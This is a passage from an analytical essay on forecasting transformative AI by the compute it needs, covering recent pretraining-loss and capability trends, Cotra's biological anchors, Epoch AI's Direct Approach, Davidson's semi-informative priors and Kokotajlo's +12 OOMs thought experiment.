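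The straight-line relationship is an assumption, and ECI's history casts some doubt on it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. If each OOM has added the same number of points throughout, and physical compute has kept growing fivefold a year, S must account for the whole acceleration. An algorithmic gain of 2.7-fold a year before April 2024 would have to become nearly 30-fold afterward. That may have happened, but it is equally possible that each OOM began to add more points.

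The break roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts at tasks) to work through a problem at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on ECI. The two models would be about equal on a scale based on loss, but the 22-point gap on ECI represents about a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year.

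A larger sample of later models shows the same thing. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their release dates and the pretraining loss of their underlying models. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of improvement among the best open models. Ivanov isn't sure this holds for closed models. If it does, an S measured on pretraining loss, as in Ho and colleagues' work, misses about half of recent progress.

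Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which a count of training FLOP leaves out. Developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that one to two extra orders of magnitude of training compute reduce the compute needed to run a model by about one order of magnitude. A company with millions of users has good reason to make that trade, and the resulting model is less capable than its training compute suggests.

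Improvements in data also complicate the measurement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each combination of yearly recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were nearly independent, which supports multiplying them into a single S. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, and they argue that better model designs have mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Such designs add little to S, even though C could not have grown as it did without them.

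None of these tests comes close to measuring the capabilities forecasters care about. Ho and colleagues used Wikipedia and another standard collection of text, and Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. An advance that cuts the compute needed to predict Wikipedia text tenfold could cut the compute needed to automate a research laboratory by much more or much less. A threshold distribution in effective compute should be wider to allow for this uncertainty, even if its author is certain about the threshold on the original metric.

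### OpenAI's loss record and the smooth trend

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers. The loss is log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next word or word fragment (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). At these losses, the models typically gave the correct next word or fragment a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

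*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Under an ordinary scaling law, each additional OOM of effective compute lowers loss by less than the last. For loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute for pretraining would therefore have to grow at least seven times as fast in OOM. If it was growing by 1.1 OOM per year before February, it would now be growing by about 8 OOM per year, which is hard to believe. More likely, OpenAI's pretraining had been well below the industry's trend.

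That fits the explanation in gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim it is definitely true. OpenAI's chart shows dates instead of training FLOP, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from C and how much from S. Raschka would like to see the version with FLOP.

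Part of the kink could also come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact, and another concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact but notes that OpenAI says the test set is small. The test set consists of OpenAI's own code, and newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov found that this mattered little for open models, whose losses on code and web text moved closely together.

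Anthropic responded with its own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan sees drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, partly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

Loss and ECI show a break in trend in different years. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but ECI began to climb nearly twice as fast during that period. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell sharply while ECI stayed on trend. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, which could hide better pretraining in one measure but not the other, according to the Swedish outlet Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s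 perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Even the ECI trend looks less uniform when broken down by company. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and asked whether the speedup METR found at Anthropic was the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning arriving later. If so, a forecaster who extends the latest slope, or expects it to steepen again, is treating a one-time change as a permanent one.

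Physical compute growth can still be treated as smooth, at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Effective compute grows smoothly only when averaged over several years, and using that average to forecast the next year or two can produce large errors. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. From a loss of 0.76, reaching the middle of that range would take about five months at the 2026 slope and about three years at the earlier one.

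## Estimating the threshold from biology

To estimate the threshold for a transformative model, Cotra started from the human brain, the only known system with roughly the right abilities. She looked for ways to count the computation that goes into producing a brain, then adjusted for the differences between the brain and the AI models of 2020, her base year.

### From a brain to a model

Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, estimated the brain's speed in a separate report. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, the total is around 10^15 FLOP/s. In the AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said this figure is uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude. Many people suspect that this count misses a lot of computation, perhaps inside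 the neurons. For neurons to dominate the total, each would have to do over a thousand times as much work as a synapse, because there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. Carlsmith asked experts where hidden computation might be and found most of the possibilities implausible.

Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times as much as the brain. She subtracted about one order of magnitude because the model wouldn't have to do everything a person can do, and added about two because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Eyes, for example, are smaller and sharper than cameras and take fewer resources to make.

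David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of this adjustment's reference points, which include dialysis machines, solar panels and the energy efficiency of a computer chip, have little to do with AI algorithms. The same comparison would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, although the estimate is supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020.

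The next quantity is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A typical network uses 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and Cotra thought a model working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. A model using 10^16 FLOP/s could therefore have from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She settled on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

Her formula for the compute needed to train the model is

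Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes the model to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of samples the model needs to learn from, where a sample is a stretch of experience that yields one useful training signal. H, the effective horizon length, is the length of each sample in subjective seconds.

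| Input | Central value | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| F | 10^16 FLOP | Measured synapse counts and firing rates, a modelled conversion to FLOP, and a judgement about how machines compare with brains |
| P | 3 × 10^14 | Measured ratios in existing networks, extended to a much larger one |
| K and α | 1,700 and 0.8 | A model based on theory and on the data needs of existing networks |
| H (medium case) | 8.8 hours, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds | Judgement |

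With these values, the model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 samples, or about 6.5 × 10^14, which is roughly two per parameter. Each sample takes 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 = 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so the run takes about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's median for this case is 3 × 10^34, about seven times lower. She multiplied full distributions rather than central values, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians.

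The threshold is more sensitive to F than it appears from the formula. A model with a larger F also has more parameters, so training compute grows as F^1.8. An error of two orders of magnitude in the estimate of the brain's speed would therefore move the threshold by 3.6 orders of magnitude.

The run also amounts to about 650 billion years of subjective experience. Filan asked whether training might take decades even once someone could afford it. Cotra thought developers could do most of the work in parallel, for example by learning from 100 million samples in 1,000 steps of 100,000 samples each. She was less sure that this would work for the longest horizons.

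### How much experience each training signal takes

A language model gets feedback after every word. A model that plays the strategy game StarCraft may wait ten minutes to find out whether it won, and a student may work on a hard maths problem for an hour before checking the answer. In evolution, the feedback is whether an animal reproduces, which can take years. Cotra considered feedback delays from one second to 10^9 seconds (32 years) plausible for a transformative model. She split this range into three bands of 3 OOM each, called short, medium and long horizon, and spread probability evenly within each band on a log scale.

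She regarded the long horizon as the naive default. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and ordinary training is far less efficient. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading, and DeepMind's StarCraft system, AlphaStar, trained for 400,000 subjective years, while human professionals train for a few. If researchers can't write an algorithm that learns efficiently, they may have to train a model to become an efficient learner (meta-learning). Evolution seems to have produced efficient learners this way, with feedback about once a generation, so each training sample could take months or years.

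Cotra also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward good intermediate steps, or train a model on short pieces of reasoning that it later strings together. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that lasts about 20, but it played at a high level because its fast combat tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

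Most training would probably mix horizons, and the average is very sensitive to the mix. In one of Cotra's toy models, a fraction q of the samples trains the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder trains the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, a difference that changes the compute requirement by more than 5 orders of magnitude. Nobody has measured q for a transformative task.

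*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use horizon length in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, because it is too hard to measure horizon length accurately and to account for techniques that save compute, such as training on easier tasks first.

Later progress hasn't settled the matter either, because the length of task a model can complete is different from the amount of experience behind each training signal. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten argued that the short-horizon hypothesis had been ruled out, since AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But if models that learned mainly from quick feedback can do long tasks, the short-horizon hypothesis looks more plausible.

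### The six hypotheses

The three horizon bands give three hypotheses, which Cotra calls the neural network anchors. She added three others that count biological computation differently.

| Hypothesis | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network ten times the brain's size, signals lasting up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
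| Genome | Same F, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Same network, signals lasting 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Same network, signals lasting 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any of the six | no estimate | 10% |

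The lifetime hypothesis starts with 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models need much more data than people do and partly because human-made artifacts tend to cost 3 to 5 OOM more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. The result was 10^27 FLOP, which rose to 10^28 after she excluded compute levels that developers had already tried. She gave the hypothesis only 5% because models had consistently needed far more examples than people to learn a task.

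The genome hypothesis is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes instead of complete brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so the model would have about 750 million parameters, each used in millions of operations per step instead of the usual 1 to 100. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a model soon. She found the hypothesis more plausible as a guess at how many long samples an ordinary network would need.

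Cotra also tested the genome hypothesis on a smaller problem. Mice have a genome of about the same size as ours. If genome size determines the number of samples, training a model to learn new video games as quickly as people do should have cost about $2 million in 2020. It would have cost about $200 million under the neural network formula. Nobody had built such a model despite various attempts, and Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the genome hypothesis.

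To estimate evolution's compute, she multiplied the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^21 animals alive at a time and 10^4 FLOP/s per animal. The last two figures are for nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that together they do about as much computing as all of humanity.

Cotra chose the weights by starting with the hypothesis that required the most compute and working down. She thought it about 90% likely that the compute used by evolution, or less, would be enough. As evidence that engineers can do much better than evolution, she noted that training AlphaStar took less compute than one second of evolutionary history. She put 80% on the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute, and 35% on the three hypotheses requiring the least compute together. The medium horizon got the largest weight because she expected shortcuts to reduce a naive horizon of months to hours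 or days.

### Building the mixture

A mixture adds up the hypotheses according to their weights. If w_i is the weight of hypothesis i, and G_i(C) is the probability that C is enough if that hypothesis is right, then

P(T ≤ C) = w_1 × G_1(C) + … + w_6 × G_6(C).

The sum levels off at 90%, because the last 10% of the probability belongs to amounts beyond all six.

Adding the weights in order gives a quick approximation of the mixture's median. The total reaches 25% at the short-horizon median, 35% at the genome median and 65% at the medium-horizon median, so the mixture's median is near 3 × 10^34.

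A smoother version replaces each hypothesis with a bell curve on the log scale, centered on Cotra's median and with a standard deviation of 2 OOM. This width is illustrative, since Cotra's own curves differ in width, and the lifetime and evolution curves are lopsided. With the 2 OOM width, the 10th percentile is 10^29.8 FLOP and the median is 10^34.9. The 90th percentile is above 10^41 but has no definite value, because Cotra didn't estimate how much compute the last 10% of the probability corresponds to. The 10th and 90th percentiles are therefore more than 11 OOM apart. With a standard deviation of 3 OOM, the 10th percentile drops to 10^29 and the median barely changes.

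The next table leaves out that last 10% and uses the same bell curves to compare different sets of hypotheses.

| Hypotheses kept | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, Cotra's weights | 10^29.5 | 10^34.3 | 10^40.1 |
| All six, equal weights | 10^28.1 | 10^34.1 | 10^40.9 |
| Three neural network anchors, Cotra's weights | 10^30.0 | 10^34.2 | 10^38.6 |
| Three neural network anchors, equal weights | 10^29.9 | 10^34.5 | 10^39.1 |
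| Medium horizon only | 10^31.9 | 10^34.5 | 10^37.1 |

The medians are all within half an order of magnitude of one another. Cotra ran similar checks and told Filan that the probability of transformative AI within 30 years hardly changed, though equal weights considerably changed the five- and ten-year probabilities. Astral Codex Ten found that keeping only the medium horizon barely changes the model's estimates, and questioned whether this was the method working as intended or luck.

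The median is stable mostly because the medium-horizon hypothesis is near the middle, with some hypotheses requiring less compute and others more. Any fairly balanced set of weights therefore gives about the same median. The tails are much less stable. Keeping only the medium horizon raises the 10th percentile by 2.4 OOM, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about the next decade.

Unbalanced weights move the median, and some are easy to defend. Cotra could see how someone might put only a third of the probability, instead of 80%, on the long-horizon hypothesis and those requiring less compute combined. If the rest goes to evolution, the median of the full mixture rises from 10^34.9 to about 10^40. Putting 60% on the short horizon and halving every other weight gives a median of 10^32.3. Cotra called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise, and nearly all the criticism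 she received was about them. With the bell curves above, about three-quarters of the variance among the six hypotheses comes from the distances between their medians, so a better measurement within any one hypothesis would narrow the mixture only a little.

### Whether the brain constrains a different design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the compute needed for a task depends on the method, so the brain's compute use doesn't show how much a machine with a different design will need. The first transformative AI may not have the properties that Cotra's formula describes, and part of it may not be a neural network. According to Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Yudkowsky believed that progress depends on new paradigms, so extrapolating from current algorithms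 is like expecting ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, to match GPT-3 given enough compute.

Cotra had anticipated part of this. Her estimate is for one brute-force route, and if somebody finds a cheaper one, the threshold falls. In symbols, let T_b be the compute needed by the brute-force route and T_o the compute needed by the best alternative. The threshold T is the smaller of the two, so

P(T ≤ C) ≥ P(T_b ≤ C).

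Karnofsky likewise defended the report as a soft upper bound. This is a good answer to the complaint that AI might use a different design, if the brute-force route would work at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and expected a scaled-up GPT to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design was a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. Later language models went far beyond GPT-3 while still using the transformer, so Karnofsky has been closer to right so far, although nobody has tested the design at 10^34 FLOP.

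An upper bound doesn't rule out a much lower threshold, though. Cotra still treated her distribution as a rough central estimate, arguing that shortages of data, a lack of good training environments and other obstacles would offset the chance of a route that needs less compute. That assumes two large errors in opposite directions roughly cancel, and we can't determine from the biological evidence whether they do.

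Ahuja and Schmidt summarise a different reply from Carl Shulman and another commenter, who argued that better algorithms mostly follow increases in compute because researchers soon find the best methods for whatever amount they have. If so, compute is a useful measure of progress even when designs change. But that is no reason to expect the threshold to be near the brain's compute, which was the claim Yudkowsky objected to.

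Yudkowsky also pointed out that Cotra's median date was 30 years away, which matched an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years in the future. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit that pattern very closely, and that people who had used Cotra's report had median forecasts ranging from 15 years or less to his own 40. He added that "a few decades" had been a reasonable forecast for the last few decades. The resemblance to the joke is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the threshold estimate.

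### How firm the evolution estimate is

The upper-bound argument is most persuasive at the top of the range, where it seems very likely that as much compute as evolution used would be enough. But estimates of how much evolution used vary enormously. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several and added two of their own.

| Way of counting | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Nervous systems only (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| The same, plus an environment as detailed as the game Minecraft or a weather model | 10^41 |
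| The same, allowing for luck | up to 10^47 |
| Earth's energy budget, adjusted down from the physical limit of computing | 10^45 |
| Earth's energy budget, at the brain's efficiency | 6 × 10^40 |
| Earth's energy budget, at the human body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 |
| Simulating molecules | 10^60 |

One objection is that a computer would also have to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. The forecaster Nuño Sempere gave Minecraft and atmospheric simulations as examples. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that running either for a billion years would add no more than about 10^30 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. The total would be much larger only if the simulation had to follow individual molecules. The estimate of 10^60 FLOP assumes one FLOP per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt consider too low, but it also includes every atom in ten billion people, and most of those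 atoms probably did not affect the evolution of intelligence.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that evolution was lucky. Intelligence may have required several very unlikely steps, and we would see a success either way, because observers exist only where intelligence evolved. Ege Erdil, a forecaster, put the correction for this luck at no more than 6 OOM. He also argued that it could be zero if the important abilities appeared within the last ten million years, since very unlikely steps would probably have been spread more widely over Earth's history.

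Erdil also proposed the energy method. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which limits how much computation the Earth's energy supply could have supported. After large reductions for inefficiency, Erdil arrived at 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human brain or body and got figures slightly below Cotra's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because calculating the brain's efficiency in FLOP per joule requires an estimate of its FLOP/s, and Cotra also used such an estimate.

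Other critics think 10^41 is far too high. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research would cut the weight of the evolution hypothesis from 10% to 3% because evolution searches so inefficiently. If the freed 7% goes to the hypotheses that require less compute, in proportion to their weights, the median of the mixture falls by about half an order of magnitude. Raising the evolution estimate to 10^60 has no visible effect on the median. Doubts about the evolution estimate mainly affect the probability that the threshold is out of reach this century.

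### Whether six weak hypotheses add up to knowledge

Combining Cotra's six hypotheses in a mixture makes the distribution wider, because at most one of them describes the real requirement. This differs from averaging independent measurements of the same thing, which makes the result more accurate because the errors partly cancel. The six hypotheses are also not independent, since they all use the brain's speed, which Cotra considered the most important input for that reason. If each synaptic firing takes 100 times as much compute as Carlsmith thought, all six medians rise by between 2 and 3.6 OOM. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra described the particular numbers as "very much in flux".

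Filan asked whether the biological comparison gave a false sense of precision, when looking directly at AI progress would leave us much less certain. Cotra answered that people who judge progress by how impressive AI seems can't agree on what to measure. Someone who counts the share of jobs automated may conclude that human-level AI is a thousand years away, while someone who lists vision, hearing and language as solved may say a couple of years. Compute is at least measurable, and comparisons with biology had narrowed her uncertainty to something like 10 to 80 years. This is a fair defence of the comparisons against the alternatives of 2020, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

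Karnofsky found Cotra's forecast the most informative one available, with some caveats, but he wanted it for the limited purpose of giving people who assume that transformative AI is far off a reason to reconsider. He conceded that it gives people who expect AI sooner on other grounds no positive reason to change their minds. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* also argues that the method has some value if forecasters use it privately and keep its limitations in mind.

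The mixture is fairly close to a much cruder distribution, the flat one from the earlier examples, which spreads 90% of the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude from 10^27 to 10^41 FLOP and leaves 10% for anything higher. The flat distribution's endpoints match Cotra's lifetime estimate, before she removed the low levels of compute, and her evolution estimate. Its median is 10^34.8 FLOP, compared with 10^34.9 for the mixture. Even near its peak, the mixture has only about 9% of the probability per order of magnitude, compared with 6.4% for the flat distribution.

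Biology therefore affects the median mostly through the two endpoints. The hypotheses in between matter more for near-term forecasts, because they shift probability away from the lowest amounts of compute. The chance that 10^29.8 FLOP is enough is 10% under the mixture and 18% under the flat distribution.

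## Estimating the threshold from scaling laws, broad priors and expert surveys

If biology mostly supplies two endpoints, forecasters can look elsewhere for endpoints or something better. They have extrapolated measurements of language models, started from nearly uninformative priors, imagined what engineers would build with vastly more compute, and surveyed other forecasters.

### Text that a judge can't tell from a person's

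*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) assumes that a model is competent at a task if its output can't be distinguished from that of competent humans. So if experts can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good at science as those scientists. A model can also be competent without imitating people, just as a program can be very good at Go and play nothing like a person. The compute needed for near-perfect imitation is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competence. Barnett called the method the Direct Approach because it works directly from scaling laws.

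The calculation starts with a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind derived from more than 400 language models and used to design a larger one, Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

This has the same form as the law Ho and colleagues started from, plus a constant E. D is the amount of data in tokens (words or word fragments). Even a perfect model of the text would have a loss of E, because nobody can fully predict a writer's next word. The remainder, L − E, is the model's own error. It is also the average evidence that each token of human-written text gives an ideal judge that the model didn't write it.

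The judge adds up this evidence until it is strong enough. For a judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, the theory of sequential tests gives an average of roughly

k = 1.76 × s / (L − E)

tokens. The slowdown factor s is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. If developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, L − E shrinks in proportion to C^−0.154, using the central exponents in Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*. Fooling the judge for twice as long then takes about 90 times as much compute, and ten times as long takes 6.5 OOM more.

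To choose k, Epoch AI polled its own staff, with the length of a scientific paper (about 5,600 tokens) as a reference point. The result was an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median near 21,000. Another internal poll put the slowdown at 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290. Epoch AI's central constants give these compute requirements in FLOP:

| Text the judge needs | Ideal judge | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 53 | Slowdown of 290 |
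|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens | 10^42 | 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^26 |
| 21,000 tokens | 10^46 | 10^39 | 10^35 | 10^30 |
| 222,000 tokens | 10^53 | 10^46 | 10^41 | 10^37 |

If the two polled quantities are independent and the scaling law is exact, the median is 10^34.7 FLOP and the standard deviation is about 7 orders of magnitude. The 10th and 90th percentiles are near 10^26 and 10^44. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but theirs is at least as wide. They do have a better plan for narrowing it, which is to measure the slowdown with volunteers, who could reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. The same method could predict the compute needed to master chess or Go, where the answer is already known.

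Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI multiplies each threshold's distance above 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude (OOM), by five-sevenths, which moves a threshold of 10^35 to about 10^32. Epoch AI chose this correction because it judged that the bound is probably no more than a few OOM too high. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett suggests adding 2 OOM because Hoffmann and colleagues trained on internet text, which is simpler than scientific writing, but still thought that 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms would probably be enough. When a commenter on the article objected to treating an upper bound as an overall forecast, Barnett pointed to a separate personal distribution with a median around 10^32 FLOP and a standard deviation of about 3 OOM.

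I think the estimate's weakest point is its reliance on a human judge. Inferring competence from indistinguishability is safest when the judge is ideal, but an ideal judge raises the central requirement from 10^35 to 10^46 FLOP. The lower figure assumes that whatever human judges overlook doesn't matter for doing science.

 

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach but doubted that judges are merely slow. Real judges also misread evidence, and a judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it. A model might also be nearly perfect except for an occasional obvious mistake, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated art.

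The estimate requires the scaling law to hold about 11 OOM beyond Chinchilla, and Sempere expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether it does. He also noted that researchers can estimate E only by fitting it together with the other constants. At the central threshold, L − E is about 0.004 per token, compared with about 0.2 for Chinchilla, so an error of 0.01 in E would be more than twice the remaining gap. According to Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting*, Epoch AI itself later found inconsistencies in the data DeepMind presented for the law. Sempere aptly described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

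### Starting from ignorance

Someone with no idea of the threshold's scale could use a log-uniform distribution, like the flat one in the earlier examples, to give every order of magnitude the same probability. A uniform distribution over raw FLOP would instead put 90% of the probability in the highest order of magnitude, which implies a strong opinion about the threshold.

If a log-uniform distribution runs from 10^a to 10^b FLOP, the chance that the threshold lies within the first x OOM is x / (b − a). Starting at 10^25, the upper end has a large effect:

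| Upper end | Chance that 3 more OOM are enough | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10^35 | 30% | 10^30 |
| 10^40 | 20% | 10^32.5 |
| 10^45 | 15% | 10^35 |
| 10^60 | 9% | 10^42.5 |

Each of these upper ends has some support. Barnett's soft bound is 10^35, and *A proposed method for forecasting AI* gives 10^40 as a reasonable hard bound. Erdil's energy estimate for evolution was 10^45, and simulating evolution molecule by molecule might take 10^60. The forecaster knows equally little about the next 3 OOM in every row, but the probability varies more than threefold because the rows use different upper ends, all of which are far out of reach.

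The lower end also affects the estimate. If runs up to 10^27 FLOP fail, the forecaster can raise the lower end to that value, which increases the chance for the next 3 OOM from 30% to 38% with an upper end of 10^35. Under a log-uniform distribution, each failure makes success in the next OOM more likely, until it is certain in the last one. That is reasonable if the forecaster is sure of the upper end, but one who is unsure might take a long run of failures as a sign that the threshold is very high.

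*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses a prior that behaves this second way. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who knows only the field's annual inputs and that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Each unit of input counts as a trial that might have produced AGI.

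Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown chance of success, gives the next trial a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n failures. With one failed trial a year from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. But the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research. Davidson instead sets the first-trial probability to 1/X. In his preferred version, the chance after n failures is 1/(X + n), so X = 300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

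When the input is compute, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the compute used for the largest systems, so every OOM contains the same number of trials. If x OOM have already failed, the chance of success within the next y OOM is approximately

y / (m + x + y),

where m is the number of OOM over which the forecaster originally gave even odds of success. With m at 10, the next 3 OOM have a 13% chance of success after 10 OOM of failure and a 9% chance after 20. The formula needs no upper end, but m has a similar influence. If m is 5 instead of 10, the 13% becomes 17%.

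Davidson's estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 depend heavily on the kind of trial and the first-trial probability:

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Compute gives the highest central estimate because Davidson expected it to grow quickly, so many trials would occur within a few years. His overall estimate was 8%, with low and high alternatives of 1% and 18%. To get the 8%, he gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30%, left 10% for AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI so far.

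A commenter under *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless, arguing that AI research had no clear first trial to which anyone could assign a sensible probability. Davidson replied that the trials don't have to be real, since each set of assumptions implies a distribution over the total input required, and forecasters can judge that distribution directly. This answers the complaint about trials, but the method still needs a first-trial probability, which Davidson estimated by comparison with groups such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He acknowledged that choosing these groups is highly subjective and that the first-trial probability affects the answer more than any other input. The prior also deliberately ignores what existing AI can do, so it is at most a starting point for a forecast today.

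### What engineers could do with a trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) starts with a given amount of compute and asks what people could build with it. In his thought experiment, computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, and developers have until the end of 2020 to use them. Projects that took 10^23 FLOP, such as GPT-3 and AlphaStar, can use 10^35. The probability that one of these projects produces transformative AI is an estimate of the probability that the threshold is at most 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

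Kokotajlo sketches five projects. One enlarges AlphaStar to the size of a human brain and trains it on 30,000 video games. Another trains a language model with 10^17 parameters, then arranges copies of it into organisations and keeps the ones that work best. A third simulates evolution, which would have to be a million times more efficient than Cotra's estimate for the natural process. A fourth uses automated search to design machines in detailed simulations, and the fifth runs ten billion simulated brains for a year each while adjusting their design. Kokotajlo thought each project would probably succeed and put the overall probability at 90%, compared with Cotra's estimate of about 50%. Raising Cotra's probability to 80% while keeping the shape of her distribution below 10^35 would bring her median date forward by about ten years, to around 2040.

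The sketches mostly describe how developers would spend the compute, and Kokotajlo later acknowledged that he had left readers to draw their own conclusions about what the results could do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, considered a smaller version of the simulated-brain project. A similar search for a working worm brain, which has only 302 neurons, would cost about $3, yet Shah had not heard of anyone producing one. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron because their genes can specify each neuron individually, but he considered the simulated-brain project the least likely of the five to work. He also came to see ways all five might fail, and gave a 20% chance that scaling laws would level off within 6 OOM.

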